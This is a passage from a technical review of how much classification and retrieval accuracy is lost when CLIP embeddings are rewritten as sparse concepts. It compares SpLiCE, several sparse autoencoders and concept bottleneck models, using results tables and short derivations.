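| | 117 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MIT States | 4 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| | 7 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| | 27 | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.883 |

Taken at face value, these are the best results reported for SpLiCE. Three words per image would be enough to sort photographs into a hundred classes with 95% accuracy. The remaining accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 is two points, with standard deviations below half a point over three runs, and it doesn't shrink as the number of words per image increases from 3 to 117.

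The dense embeddings' accuracies, 97% on CIFAR-100 and 88.3% on MIT States, look too high. Radford and colleagues report a linear-probe accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-100 for OpenAI's CLIP with the same image encoder, and less than 90% for their largest models. They trained their probes on the features before the final projection, and OpenCLIP learned from different data, but neither difference is likely to explain a 17-point gap. The dense results look even stranger given that the same OpenCLIP model has a zero-shot accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-100 and 46.9% on MIT States.

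The probes may have been scored on something easier than the usual accuracy, such as whether the right class is among the first five guesses. That would explain the flat rows, because scores near the maximum can't differ much between 3 and 117 words. Until someone repeats the experiment with a dense baseline that matches published values, these tables shouldn't count as evidence that a few words preserve the information a probe can find.

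Another of their experiments was less favourable. On CelebA, a probe trained on SpLiCE's codes reached 0.89 for gender, while zero-shot classification with the same method reached 0.97. Labelled examples normally help, so the eight-point gap suggests that either the codes are a poor input for a linear classifier or the probe was badly tuned. The probe used logistic regression with a penalty that favours few non-zero coefficients. They report no probe on dense embeddings for this task, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using the codes instead.

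### What later comparisons found

Later papers have used SpLiCE as a baseline for their own methods. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the LAION vocabulary on classification, retrieval and video tasks. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) ran the official SpLiCE code on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with ViT-L/14, a larger image encoder. The retrieval figures below are the percentage of queries for which a correct item came first.

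| Task | Source | Dense | SpLiCE | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Peirone and colleagues | 61.9 | 42.9 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet, 500 classes | Gordon and colleagues | 75 | 48 | 27 |
| Flickr30k, caption from image | Peirone and colleagues | 67.2 | 36.4 | 30.7 |
| Flickr30k, image from caption | Peirone and colleagues | 63.6 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| MSCOCO, caption from image | Peirone and colleagues | 51.9 | 32.3 | 19.6 |
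| MSCOCO, image from caption | Peirone and colleagues | 47.5 | 29.9 | 17.6 |

These losses are several times larger than most of those in the original paper. Neither comparison lists SpLiCE's number of active concepts beside its accuracy, so we can't place the results on the original curves. Gordon and colleagues report that the ten largest concepts carried 89% of the "energy" of SpLiCE's codes (the sum of the squared weights), so the codes were effectively short even if they also included many small weights. Both groups were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune SpLiCE. A different penalty or the addition of class names would probably have narrowed the gap on ImageNet. Still, two independent groups using different sizes of CLIP both found losses there far larger than one or two points.

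Retrieval is the more demanding task, so one would expect a short list of words to do worse on it. Bhalla and colleagues tested retrieval on subsets of 1,024 MSCOCO images. They report that words did better than the other dictionaries when the codes were very sparse, but that with more than 30 active concepts, the dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding an image from its caption. This comparison ranks the dictionaries but doesn't show how far each one is from CLIP's performance.

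The results of Peirone and colleagues fill this gap, though their MSCOCO test must differ from the usual one. Their small CLIP finds the right image for 47.5% of captions, whereas Radford and colleagues report 37.8% for a much larger model, so Peirone and colleagues probably ranked smaller pools of images. The dense and sparse versions faced the same test, however, and the sparse version still does worse when a correct item only has to be among the first ten. On MSCOCO, the share of images with a correct caption in the first ten falls from 90.2% with the dense version to 76.4% with the sparse one.

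Another test measured how well the reconstructions preserve CLIP's own predictions, right or wrong. SpLiCE scored 51.3% on ImageNet, which suggests that it changes CLIP's answer for nearly half of the images. It scored 38.1% for the top-ranked caption on MSCOCO.

SpLiCE does better when there are few alternatives. In EgoMCQ, a model matches a description to one of five first-person video clips. With Perception Encoder, a newer vision-language model, SpLiCE lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 79.0% when the clips came from different videos, and from 37.6% to 34.6% when they came from the same video.

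On one video comparison task, SpLiCE loses almost no accuracy if its word weights are compared directly instead of the embeddings rebuilt from them. The task, ConVisBench, measures how well a method judges the similarity of two videos in respects such as their main objects or location. The score is the rank correlation with human ratings, where 100 means perfect agreement on the order. Dense Perception Encoder embeddings averaged 51.7, SpLiCE's word weights 50.9, and the rebuilt embeddings 44.7. The word weights beat the dense embeddings on main objects (62.1 to 57.5) but did much worse on main subjects (47.7 to 57.9), which makes sense for a vocabulary that mostly yields nouns.

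Peirone and colleagues' own method, GRACE, also loses accuracy when it rebuilds embeddings from words. Unlike SpLiCE, it trains a network to choose the weights and a rotation that moves word embeddings into the region occupied by image embeddings. It is designed to preserve the similarities between images rather than match each embedding on its own. GRACE reached 48.0% on ImageNet and 41.8% for finding captions on MSCOCO. These scores are better than SpLiCE's but 14 and 10 points below dense CLIP's, even though GRACE was trained on ImageNet images with a vocabulary from ImageNet captions.

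Gordon and colleagues come much closer, with 74% accuracy on the 500 ImageNet classes compared with 75% for CLIP. The atoms in their method are directions learned from paired images and texts, each labelled afterwards with the name of a class. Accuracy was highest when about half of the weights were non-zero, so the most accurate version used far more than a few atoms.

SpLiCE's ImageNet score suggests that it often doesn't reproduce CLIP's predictions. This is a problem even though *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE as primarily a method of interpretation rather than a classification model, and many people use it that way. An interpretation of CLIP still has to reproduce CLIP's predictions.

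### Is the lost content only "non-semantic"?

Bhalla and colleagues believe that accuracy is high despite the low cosine similarity because CLIP encodes some "non-semantic" noise along with the meaning of an image, contrary to their second condition. Words can capture only the meaning, so the reconstruction ends up far from the original without losing anything that a semantic task needs.

The remainder also holds semantic information. Performance falls on VOC2007, ImageNet and retrieval, which involve semantic tasks such as detecting a sheep in a photograph, identifying the species of a duck, and matching a picture to its caption. Adding class names to the vocabulary also raises accuracy, and the new words could not have recovered information about species unless the old ones had left it in the remainder.

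Semantic information is also hard to distinguish from non-semantic information. The paper gives lighting and camera orientation as examples of $\epsilon$, the part that CLIP should ignore. But the words that SpLiCE finds in MSCOCO images include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which Bhalla and colleagues cite as signs that CLIP encodes perspective, lighting and colour. So the word list captures some of the supposed noise while leaving some of the meaning in the remainder.

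The lasso itself suggests a simpler explanation, because its solution limits how far the remainder $r$ can point towards any word:

$$d_k \cdot r = \lambda \;\text{ if } a_k > 0, \qquad d_k \cdot r \le \lambda \;\text{ if } a_k = 0$$

Suppose two class names are both active words in SpLiCE's description of an image. Dropping the remainder, the part of the embedding that the words don't capture, lowers both classes' scores by the same amount, $\lambda$, so their order cannot change, however large the remainder is. If only one name is active, the other class can gain on it by at most $\lambda$, unless the remainder points away from the inactive name. In practice this holds only approximately, because the class texts contain a template such as "A photo of a dog" and SpLiCE adds the image average back in. Still, SpLiCE limits the error along the directions of its own words, and zero-shot classification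 often uses these directions.

The calculation fits most of the results, with VOC2007 the exception. Classes with common names lose little accuracy, and rare species lose more until their names are added to the vocabulary. Random and learned dictionaries do worse than words, even at similar or better cosine similarity, because nothing limits the dot product between their remainder and the class texts. Retrieval suffers for the same reason, since captions are not atoms either. This explanation doesn't require distinguishing meaning from noise, only knowing whether the vocabulary includes what the task tests.

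Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, approach the same loss statistically. They first test whether the embeddings contain any concepts to find. If the embeddings had no preferred directions, randomly rotating each image's coordinates would leave the overall distribution unchanged. They apply such rotations to ImageNet images, using coordinates along the main axes of variation, and compare two measures of structure before and after. The values for the real embeddings fell far outside the range for the rotated ones, while embeddings of pure-noise images showed no significant difference (p = 0.62 and 0.81).

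Their method looks for the preferred directions by finding the main axes of variation and rotating them with Varimax, so that each image has a few large coordinates and many small ones. On ImageNet validation images, its reconstructions had a higher cosine similarity to the originals than SpLiCE's at a comparable number of concepts. The comparison is not entirely even, because the count for their method includes all the directions shared across images, any of which may be active for a given image, while the count for SpLiCE includes only the few words it picks for each image.

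The better cosine similarity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zhao and colleagues don't report SpLiCE's accuracy, but they test their own reconstructions from 50 concepts in zero-shot classification. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5% on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and fell from 81.2% to 78.1% for hair colour on CelebA. Both tasks have only two classes, and 50 concepts is more than Bhalla and colleagues recommend.

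They also prove a lower bound that they present as a limitation of fixed vocabularies like SpLiCE's. If the embeddings are exact combinations of some true concepts $C^*$, and the vocabulary $D$ cannot reproduce these, then the error of any reconstruction is at least

$$\sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \min_P \lVert DP - C^* \rVert$$

where $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ measures how strongly the weakest true concept occurs in the data. The theorem is correct, but it hardly applies to SpLiCE. The matrix $P$ may contain any numbers at all, positive or negative, and as many of them as one likes. With 15,000 words in a space of 512 dimensions, combinations of that kind can almost certainly reproduce any direction exactly. Then $\delta$ is zero and so is the bound. This agrees with the finding that SpLiCE recovers CLIP's accuracy once it may use 512 concepts.

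The vocabulary therefore has enough directions. SpLiCE loses accuracy because it can use only a few words at a time, their weights must be positive, and the penalty shrinks those weights. The ban on negative weights seems to matter least. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights on CIFAR-100, the cosine similarity improved only marginally, and the word lists began to include things that weren't in the picture.

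## Do learned features lose less than words?

SpLiCE has to rebuild image embeddings from word embeddings, which lie in another part of the space. A dictionary learned from the image embeddings avoids this problem, because training can place the atoms wherever they shrink the remainder most. Most researchers now learn such dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and call its atoms features.

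### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an embedding into a sparse code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an embedding. The standard design, as Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, present it, is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(z - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat z = Da + b$$

The vector $b$ is a learned offset near the centre of the embeddings, and it serves the same purpose as the image average in SpLiCE. Each row of $W$ belongs to one feature, and its dot product with $z - b$ measures how strongly that feature is present. The numbers in $c$ shift these values, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so the weights in the code $a$ are never negative. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ together, without labels or class names, to make the squared error $\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2$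 small over many embeddings.

ReLU alone leaves many features active, so the design needs another way to limit them. One option is to penalize the total weight in the training loss. SpLiCE uses the same penalty, which also shrinks the weights that remain. Another option is top-k selection, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder gives four features the values 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.8, ReLU keeps the first three, while top-k selection with $k = 2$ keeps 2.1 and 1.4 at full strength. Top-k avoids the shrinkage but gives an image of a plain wall as many features as an image of a crowded street. A variant, BatchTopK, shares one budget of features across a batch of images, so the street can use more features than the wall.

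Zaigrajew and colleagues wanted to avoid fixing $k$ in advance. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, applies top-k selection several times to the same encoder output, with $k$ rising from 64 to the size of the whole dictionary. It then adds up the errors of all the reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert z - \hat z_i \rVert^2$$

The features selected at a small $k$ are always among those selected at a larger one, so training pushes the most useful features into the smallest selections. One version gives every $k$ the same weight $\alpha_i$, and another gives more weight to small values of $k$. After training, the user can choose any $k$ or skip the selection and keep every feature whose activation is positive after ReLU. Zaigrajew and colleagues skip it in their main results.

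### Where the autoencoder goes

An SAE can rewrite the final embedding, as SpLiCE does, or the activations at some layer inside the image encoder. In the second case, the remaining layers run on the reconstruction and may reduce or amplify its errors. Either way, researchers can compare the model's output with and without the SAE. These tests normally keep the dense embeddings of the class texts, so any loss comes from the image side.

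Many papers report only how well the SAE rebuilds the vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five kinds of dictionary on 600,000 embeddings of MSCOCO data from each of four models: CLIP, its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. On all four, the three types of SAE reached a higher R² than the older methods at the same number of active concepts, with BatchTopK slightly ahead of the others. This is good evidence that SAEs are the best of these methods at rebuilding embeddings. But the SpLiCE experiments showed that one dictionary can rebuild embeddings better than another and still give lower classification accuracy, so these results don't show how much accuracy is lost.

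### Eighty per cent sparsity is a thousand features

Zaigrajew and colleagues report the best reconstruction figures for CLIP. Their abstract gives a cosine similarity of 0.99 and less than 0.1 of the variance unexplained, while "maintaining 80% sparsity", meaning that 80% of the features are zero.

The main experiments use ViT-L/14, whose embedding has 768 coordinates, and a dictionary of 6,144 features. If 80% of these features are zero, about 1,230 are active, so the sparse code has about 60% more non-zero numbers than the dense embedding it replaces. It also has about 40 times as many concepts as the 30 that Bhalla and colleagues regard as the upper end of what people can use.

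A close fit is much less surprising with that many active atoms. By a theorem of Carathéodory, any vector in 768 dimensions that is a positive combination of some atoms can be rebuilt exactly from at most 768 of them. The SAE has more active atoms than that, but it still has something to learn, because a single pass through an encoder won't usually find the exact combination.

The percentage becomes more misleading as the dictionary grows. These are the results for the Matryoshka version that favours small values of $k$, with the number of active features worked out from the share of zeros:

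| Features in dictionary | Share that are zero | Active features | Cosine similarity | Probe predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 82.9% | about 1,050 | 0.997 | 98.7% |
| 12,288 | 88.4% | about 1,430 | 0.998 | 98.9% |
| 24,576 | 92.7% | about 1,790 | 0.999 | 99.2% |

Zaigrajew and colleagues write that their method improves in both sparsity and fit as the dictionary grows. The percentage of features that are active does fall, but the number of active features rises by 70%, so a reader has more features to interpret.

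The counts of active features are somewhat doubtful. An SAE that keeps 64 of 6,144 features must leave about 99% or more of them at zero, but the paper lists 95% for this SAE, which would mean about 307 active features. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and whatever caused it may also have inflated the Matryoshka counts.

The last column of the table reports the paper's downstream test. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a linear probe on dense embeddings of ImageNet images, gave it the reconstructions, and counted how often its prediction stayed the same. The result, which they label accuracy, measures agreement with the dense model. They ran the test on ImageNet's training images. If the probe was fitted to those same images, its predictions would be unusually unlikely to change, and they might change more often on new images.

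Their top-k results are more useful for judging short codes, because $k$ caps the number of active features. With a dictionary of 12,288 features, 92.7% of predictions stayed the same at $k = 64$, 95.1% at $k = 128$ and 98.4% at $k = 256$.

A rough calculation shows why the changes become common at this point. Take two class texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8, which puts them 0.63 apart. If an embedding and its reconstruction have a cosine similarity of 0.997 and both have length one, they are 0.08 apart. An error of that length in a random direction would typically change the lead of one class over the other by

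$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.63}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.002$$

At $k = 64$ the cosine similarity is 0.911, the distance is 0.42, and the typical change is about 0.01. At CLIP's temperature, an error of this size can easily reverse a close decision. Real errors aren't random in direction, because an SAE uses its features mostly for what is common in its training data. Errors will tend to fall on whatever is rare there, so the average can look harmless even when some classes are badly affected.

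Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether the Matryoshka design helps with short codes by keeping only the largest weights in each code and gradually adding more. With the fewest features, an ordinary SAE trained at $k = 32$ rebuilt the embeddings slightly better than the Matryoshka SAE. The ordinary SAE stopped improving soon after 32 features, while the Matryoshka SAE kept improving and overtook it. The Matryoshka design is therefore more flexible, but its advantage is mostly in codes too long for people to read.

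The Matryoshka SAE has a clearer advantage on inputs unlike its training data. When Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs on images and tested them on captions, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.971 to the original text embeddings, compared with only 0.585 for the SAE with $k = 64$. This difference matters when one dictionary is used to rewrite both images and texts.

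### Can a reconstruction improve the model?

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, released with more than 80 trained SAEs and related networks. Those for CLIP work inside ViT-B/32, an encoder that splits an image into about 50 patches and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers update these vectors in turn. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and its final state becomes the image embedding.

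Joseph and colleagues found that images needed far more active features than text. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, use 12 to 74 features per token (a word or part of a word), while their image SAEs used 500 or more per patch. For the ReLU SAEs that rewrite the full state of every patch, the average reaches about 2,070. After eleven of the twelve layers, it exceeds 768, the number of entries in the vectors being replaced.

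Joseph and colleagues suggest several reasons. Images may be denser in information than text, and each patch makes up a larger share of its input than a token does in GPT-2, which reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The training methods also come from work on language models, and methods designed for images might produce shorter codes. Joseph and colleagues leave the question open. They trained SAEs with $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, but these still contained features that responded to unrelated things, which they take as a sign that $k$ may need to be higher.

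Joseph and colleagues' most surprising result is that inserting an SAE reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss. With $k = 64$ on the class token, this happened after each of the last five layers. The largest drop came after the final layer, where the classification loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. They suggest that the sparse code may improve classification by removing noise. Limited to 64 features, the SAE would keep the main content of the image and discard incidental detail that interferes with classification.

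The size of the loss makes this hard to accept as it stands. Guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of $\ln 1000 = 6.908$, so the dense model appears to be only slightly better than guessing. A working CLIP model is far better than that. The likeliest explanation is that the loss comes from raw cosine similarities, without dividing by CLIP's temperature. In that case it is approximately

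$$\ln 1000 - (s_{\text{true}} - \bar s)$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the image's similarity to the correct class text and $\bar s$ is its average similarity to all the class texts. The reported improvement then means that the correct class's lead over the *average* class grew from about 0.146 to 0.150. Accuracy depends on its lead over the *strongest rival*, which may have grown by just as much.

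The loss can fall without any gain in accuracy. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, dropping "grass" raised the image's similarity to class B. If B had been the correct class, the loss might have fallen even though no prediction had improved.

Joseph and colleagues also tested DINO, a vision model trained without text, whose loss is on a normal scale. Using an SAE lowered the loss after five of the twelve layers, at best from 1.885 to 1.869, and raised it after the other seven, at worst to 2.006. A small improvement therefore seems possible at some layers, but they say the mechanism is unclear, and most of their CLIP sets don't show a significant improvement. To test the denoising explanation, one could compare the SAE with a plain projection onto the main axes of variation, which also removes detail but has no features. If the projection lowered the loss just as much,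 the improvement would not be due to sparsity.

Results from early layers are even weaker evidence of how sparse features affect performance. After the first seven layers, rewriting the class token with 64 features left the loss practically unchanged. But the patches stayed dense, and the class token can still collect the missing information from them in later layers. An SAE at that point replaces only a small part of the model's information about the image.

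### The accuracy of a Prisma autoencoder

*Sparse CLIP* reports the accuracy figures that the Prisma paper leaves out. To get them, it reconstructs the dense vectors with a Prisma SAE applied to the class token at the last layer, then uses the reconstructed vectors for zero-shot classification.

| Test | Dense | Rebuilt by the SAE | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 67.5 | 1.3 |
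| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 53.5 | 52.4 | 1.1 |
| **Average of six general tests** | 57.5 | 56.6 | 0.9 |
| Flowers | 73.3 | 69.5 | 3.8 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 67.8 | 66.0 | 1.8 |
| Aircraft | 24.6 | 22.9 | 1.7 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 85.0 | 1.1 |
| Food | 85.5 | 84.5 | 1.0 |
| Pets | 89.6 | 89.1 | 0.5 |
| **Average of six fine-grained tests** | 71.1 | 69.5 | 1.6 |

These losses are small but consistent, since accuracy fell on every test in the table. On ImageNet's usual 50,000 test images, a loss of 1.3 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.9, even without accounting for both versions having seen the same images, so the loss there is real. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points but not one, and the estimated loss on flowers is well above both margins.

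Performance may drop most on flowers because Joseph and colleagues trained the SAE only on ImageNet, which has very few categories of flower. That training would do little to produce features that separate one species from another. If so, the problem resembles SpLiCE's difficulty with species of duck, but with learned features instead of words. A broader training set might reduce the loss, but *Sparse CLIP* doesn't test that.

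The SAE averaged 916 active features on ImageNet and 1,008 on a collection of web images. The accuracy table lists its sparsity as 2.8%, which would be nearly 1,400 of its 49,152 features, so the exact number during these tests is uncertain. It was certainly not the SAE with $k = 64$ that lowered the loss after the final layer. In the Prisma tables, two ReLU SAEs that rewrite the class token after this layer raised the loss, so the fall in accuracy with a different SAE doesn't contradict the earlier result.

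The baseline may also be mislabeled. *Sparse CLIP* calls it "OpenAI ViT-B/32", but published ImageNet results for OpenAI's model of that size are around 63%, not the 68.8% in the table. It is more likely an OpenCLIP model with the same architecture and different training data. Prisma supports OpenCLIP models, and its paper names the architecture but not the source of the weights used for the SAEs. The drop from 68.8% to 67.5% is still meaningful if both rows come from the same model, but comparing the 67.5% with results for OpenAI's CLIP would wrongly suggest that the SAE improved accuracy.

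### Words and features at the same length

On ImageNet, the difference between the methods is large. SpLiCE lost 19 points in the tests by Peirone and colleagues, and the Prisma SAE lost 1.3. SpLiCE preserved about half of CLIP's zero-shot predictions on ImageNet, while 64 learned features preserved 93% of a probe's predictions. Probes and zero-shot classifiers differ in how easily their predictions change, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

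The advantage of learned features disappears on SUN397. SpLiCE lost about one point there with 20 to 35 words, while the Prisma SAE lost 1.8 points with about thirty times as many features. The SpLiCE figures are rounded and the models differ, so this doesn't show that words are better on scenes, only that using many more features doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

Words clearly outperformed learned dictionaries of the same size in Bhalla and colleagues' zero-shot tests. Those dictionaries were not SAEs, but like SAEs they were learned by minimising squared error, which does not specifically preserve the directions that separate the class texts. An SAE therefore needs enough features to make the error small in every direction, whereas SpLiCE limits the error in the directions of its own words.

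This would explain why words do well in very short codes and learned features in long ones. It also suggests that their performance should cross, perhaps between 30 and a few hundred active concepts, and that the crossing point should depend on how well the vocabulary covers the classes. A simple experiment could find that point by training SAEs with $k$ from 10 to 300 on the final embedding and comparing their zero-shot accuracy with SpLiCE's on the same model, classes and templates. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained an SAE with $k = 32$, but their agreement figures start at $k = 64$.

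A fair comparison should also consider that learned features, unlike words, don't come with names. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple naming method in *Discover-then-Name*. It embeds a large vocabulary with CLIP's text encoder and gives each feature the word whose embedding is closest to its atom. Zaigrajew and colleagues applied this method with SpLiCE's single words, but required a high similarity, a clear lead over the second-best word and no more than one word per feature. Only 140 of the 6,144 features in their Matryoshka SAE met these criteria, and 238 in the SAE with $k = 64$. Many of the rest may still be meaningful, since the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "blue" and "bleu" that can keep the best word from having a clear lead. But most of the thousand active features in a Matryoshka code would have no reliable one-word name.

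SpLiCE returns the same list every time, but the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting point. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings and matched their features as well as possible. The average similarity was only 0.16, where 1 means identical dictionaries. Most of the disagreement came from features that were hardly used. The 512 strongest of the 4,096 features carried about 99% of the total weight and had a similarity of 0.92.

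Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that SAEs reliably recover a core set of features, which seems right for describing typical images. This finding is less reassuring for classification, because a feature that identifies a rare orchid would have almost no weight across a whole dataset but would still determine whether that species is classified correctly. *Sparse CLIP* reports only one Prisma dictionary, so we don't know how much the 3.8-point loss on flowers would vary between training runs.

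### Comparing codes without rebuilding the embedding

All the accuracy figures so far come from reconstructions, which are dense vectors. Some uses need the sparse code itself, such as a search engine that matches images and captions by the concepts they share. Such matching is much harder for an SAE because most of its features respond only to images or only to text, so the codes of an image and its caption can have a similarity near zero.

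*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for CLIP ViT-B/32. It compares the codes directly by cosine similarity, without the decoder, and averages the results over three training runs.

| Autoencoder | Squared error on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | MSCOCO, caption from image | MSCOCO, image from caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both images and texts | 0.118 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
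| One for both, with a penalty for using different features | 0.134 | 26.6 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Separate ones for images and texts | 0.116 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Separate ones, features matched afterwards | 0.116 | 25.1 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The paper's table has no dense baseline, but the small CLIP model that Peirone and colleagues tested reached 61.9% on ImageNet, so even the best of these codes probably loses more than 30 points. The third row is at chance level because feature 217 of the image SAE is unrelated to feature 217 of the text SAE. Renumbering the text features raises accuracy from 0.1% to 25.1% without changing any reconstruction, so reconstruction quality doesn't measure whether the codes can be compared.

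Lee and colleagues looked for the right numbering by checking which image feature and which text feature tended to be active together on matching pairs. The matched features often pointed in quite different directions. One pair that responded to baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Because the directions differ, a single SAE can rebuild both embeddings more accurately with a separate atom for each, which is why it splits the concept in two.

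They also work out the price of forcing the two together. If the image direction and the text direction have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the best single atom lies halfway between them, and the share of the concept's squared weight that it misses is

$$\frac{1 - \rho}{2}$$

For baseball, this error is 21%. Under their simplified assumptions, a penalty that rewards shared features has no effect until it reaches a certain strength, when it merges the two atoms and introduces the whole error at once.

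Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, are more optimistic about shared features. They assume that a concept common to images and texts has the same average squared weight in both, and add a small term to the training loss that rewards overlap between the codes of a matching image and caption. On artificial data with known concepts, this aligned SAE recovered shared concepts much better than the ordinary one and didn't invent any where none existed.

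They then trained both kinds on six vision-language models and sorted the features by whether they responded to one modality or to both. According to their analysis, a small set of features active in both produces the whole match between images and texts. Features specific to one modality account for the modality gap, and removing them closes it without harming performance. A few of the strongest of these behave like a constant added to every image or every text.

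If this is right, much of what an SAE stores is unnecessary for classification and retrieval, and a shorter code could be as accurate on those tasks. The evidence is weaker for the original small CLIP model than for the others. Dhimoïla and colleagues' robustness score, which should be near zero if the shared features are sufficient by themselves, is 0.125 for this model and at most 0.021 for the other five. The aligned SAE also reconstructs this model's embeddings less well, with R² falling from 0.859 to 0.837, compared with changes of about 0.01 or less for the other models. Showing that some features can be removed also does not establish that the remaining ones match dense CLIP, because the reconstruction had already lost 12 to 26% of the variance before any were removed.

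The two papers also disagree about the method. When Lee and colleagues added the alignment reward of Dhimoïla and colleagues to their own shared SAE, ImageNet accuracy fell from 15.7% to 13.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. They used a different type of SAE, so this result doesn't show that the reward fails in the design it was made for. Their matching experiment shows that features specific to one modality do contain shared meaning, at least in an ordinary SAE. Both papers' findings could be true, because the alignment reward changes the dictionary and may store shared content in common features, where an ordinary SAE would store it in pairs of separate features.

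Language-model researchers have trained probes directly on codes, which avoids having to match images with texts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on dense activations and found no consistent overall advantage for the SAE features. *Sparse CLIP* cites this as an example of sparse features underperforming dense ones, but the lack of an advantage is a weaker finding than a loss. Someone who wants SAE features because they are easier to read needs them only to come within an acceptable margin of the dense activations. The study suggests that readable features shouldn't be expected to make a classifier more accurate, but its evidence comes from text, where codes are much shorter than the ones Joseph and colleagues found for images.

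## Can accuracy be kept by leaving dense information in place?

SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders lose accuracy when the user discards the part of the dense embedding that the concepts don't capture. A hybrid model keeps this information by adding a second path that uses the dense embedding to supplement the predictions made from concepts. This recovers most or all of the accuracy, but people can interpret only the concept path.

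### A bottleneck with a way around it

A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "striped" or "wing shape", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Early versions needed concept labels for every training image. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this by adding the bottleneck to an already trained model.

They start by finding a vector $c_i$ for each concept. One way is to take 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to separate their embeddings, and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary. With CLIP they can instead embed the concept's name, as SpLiCE does. The score of concept $i$ for an image with embedding $z$ is its projection onto the concept vector:

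$$s_i = \frac{z \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

A linear classifier, trained with a penalty that favours zero weights, then predicts the class from the scores. The penalty makes the classifier sparse but not the scores. With 170 concepts, nearly every image has 170 non-zero scores, far more than the 10 to 30 active concepts recommended for SpLiCE.

For the hybrid version, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the concept vectors and the classifier. They then fit a second linear classifier, called the residual predictor, to the dense embedding so that the sum of the two classifiers' outputs predicts the labels as well as possible. Because the residual predictor is fitted last, a user can remove it to recover the original concept-only model.

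| Task | Concepts | Original model | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff (20 kinds of object) | 170 | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 112 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 8 | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

The first three rows use CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the others use ordinary image networks. The figures are accuracies, with two exceptions. COCO-Stuff is measured by mean average precision, and the skin lesion task by the chance that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one.

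Yuksekgonul and colleagues say in their abstract that a model can be given a bottleneck "without sacrificing model performance". The only exception they note for the concept-only model is CIFAR-100, where it loses 18 points. But it also loses 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ISIC, where they write that eight concepts match the original model. The claim is much closer to true for the hybrid, which loses at most 2.1 points.

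Better concepts narrow the gap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concept names from ConceptNet, a public network of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and embedded them with CLIP. The concept-only model then reached 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 206 concepts and 60.0% on CIFAR-100 with 527, while the hybrids reached 87.4% and 69.1%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the CLIP model was small and the largest task had 200 classes. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a successor that obtains its concept scores by sparse decomposition. Its accuracy, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, rises with the number of concepts and nearly levels off at 300. A longer concept list can therefore provide some of the accuracy that the residual would otherwise provide, though it gives the reader more to interpret.

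### Why the residual recovers the accuracy

The hybrid's success follows almost entirely from its design. Put the concept vectors, divided by their squared lengths, into the rows of a matrix $S$, so that the scores are $Sz$. Let $W$ be the weights of the concept classifier and $R$ those of the residual predictor. Leaving out constants, the hybrid computes

$$W S z + R z = (WS + R)\, z$$

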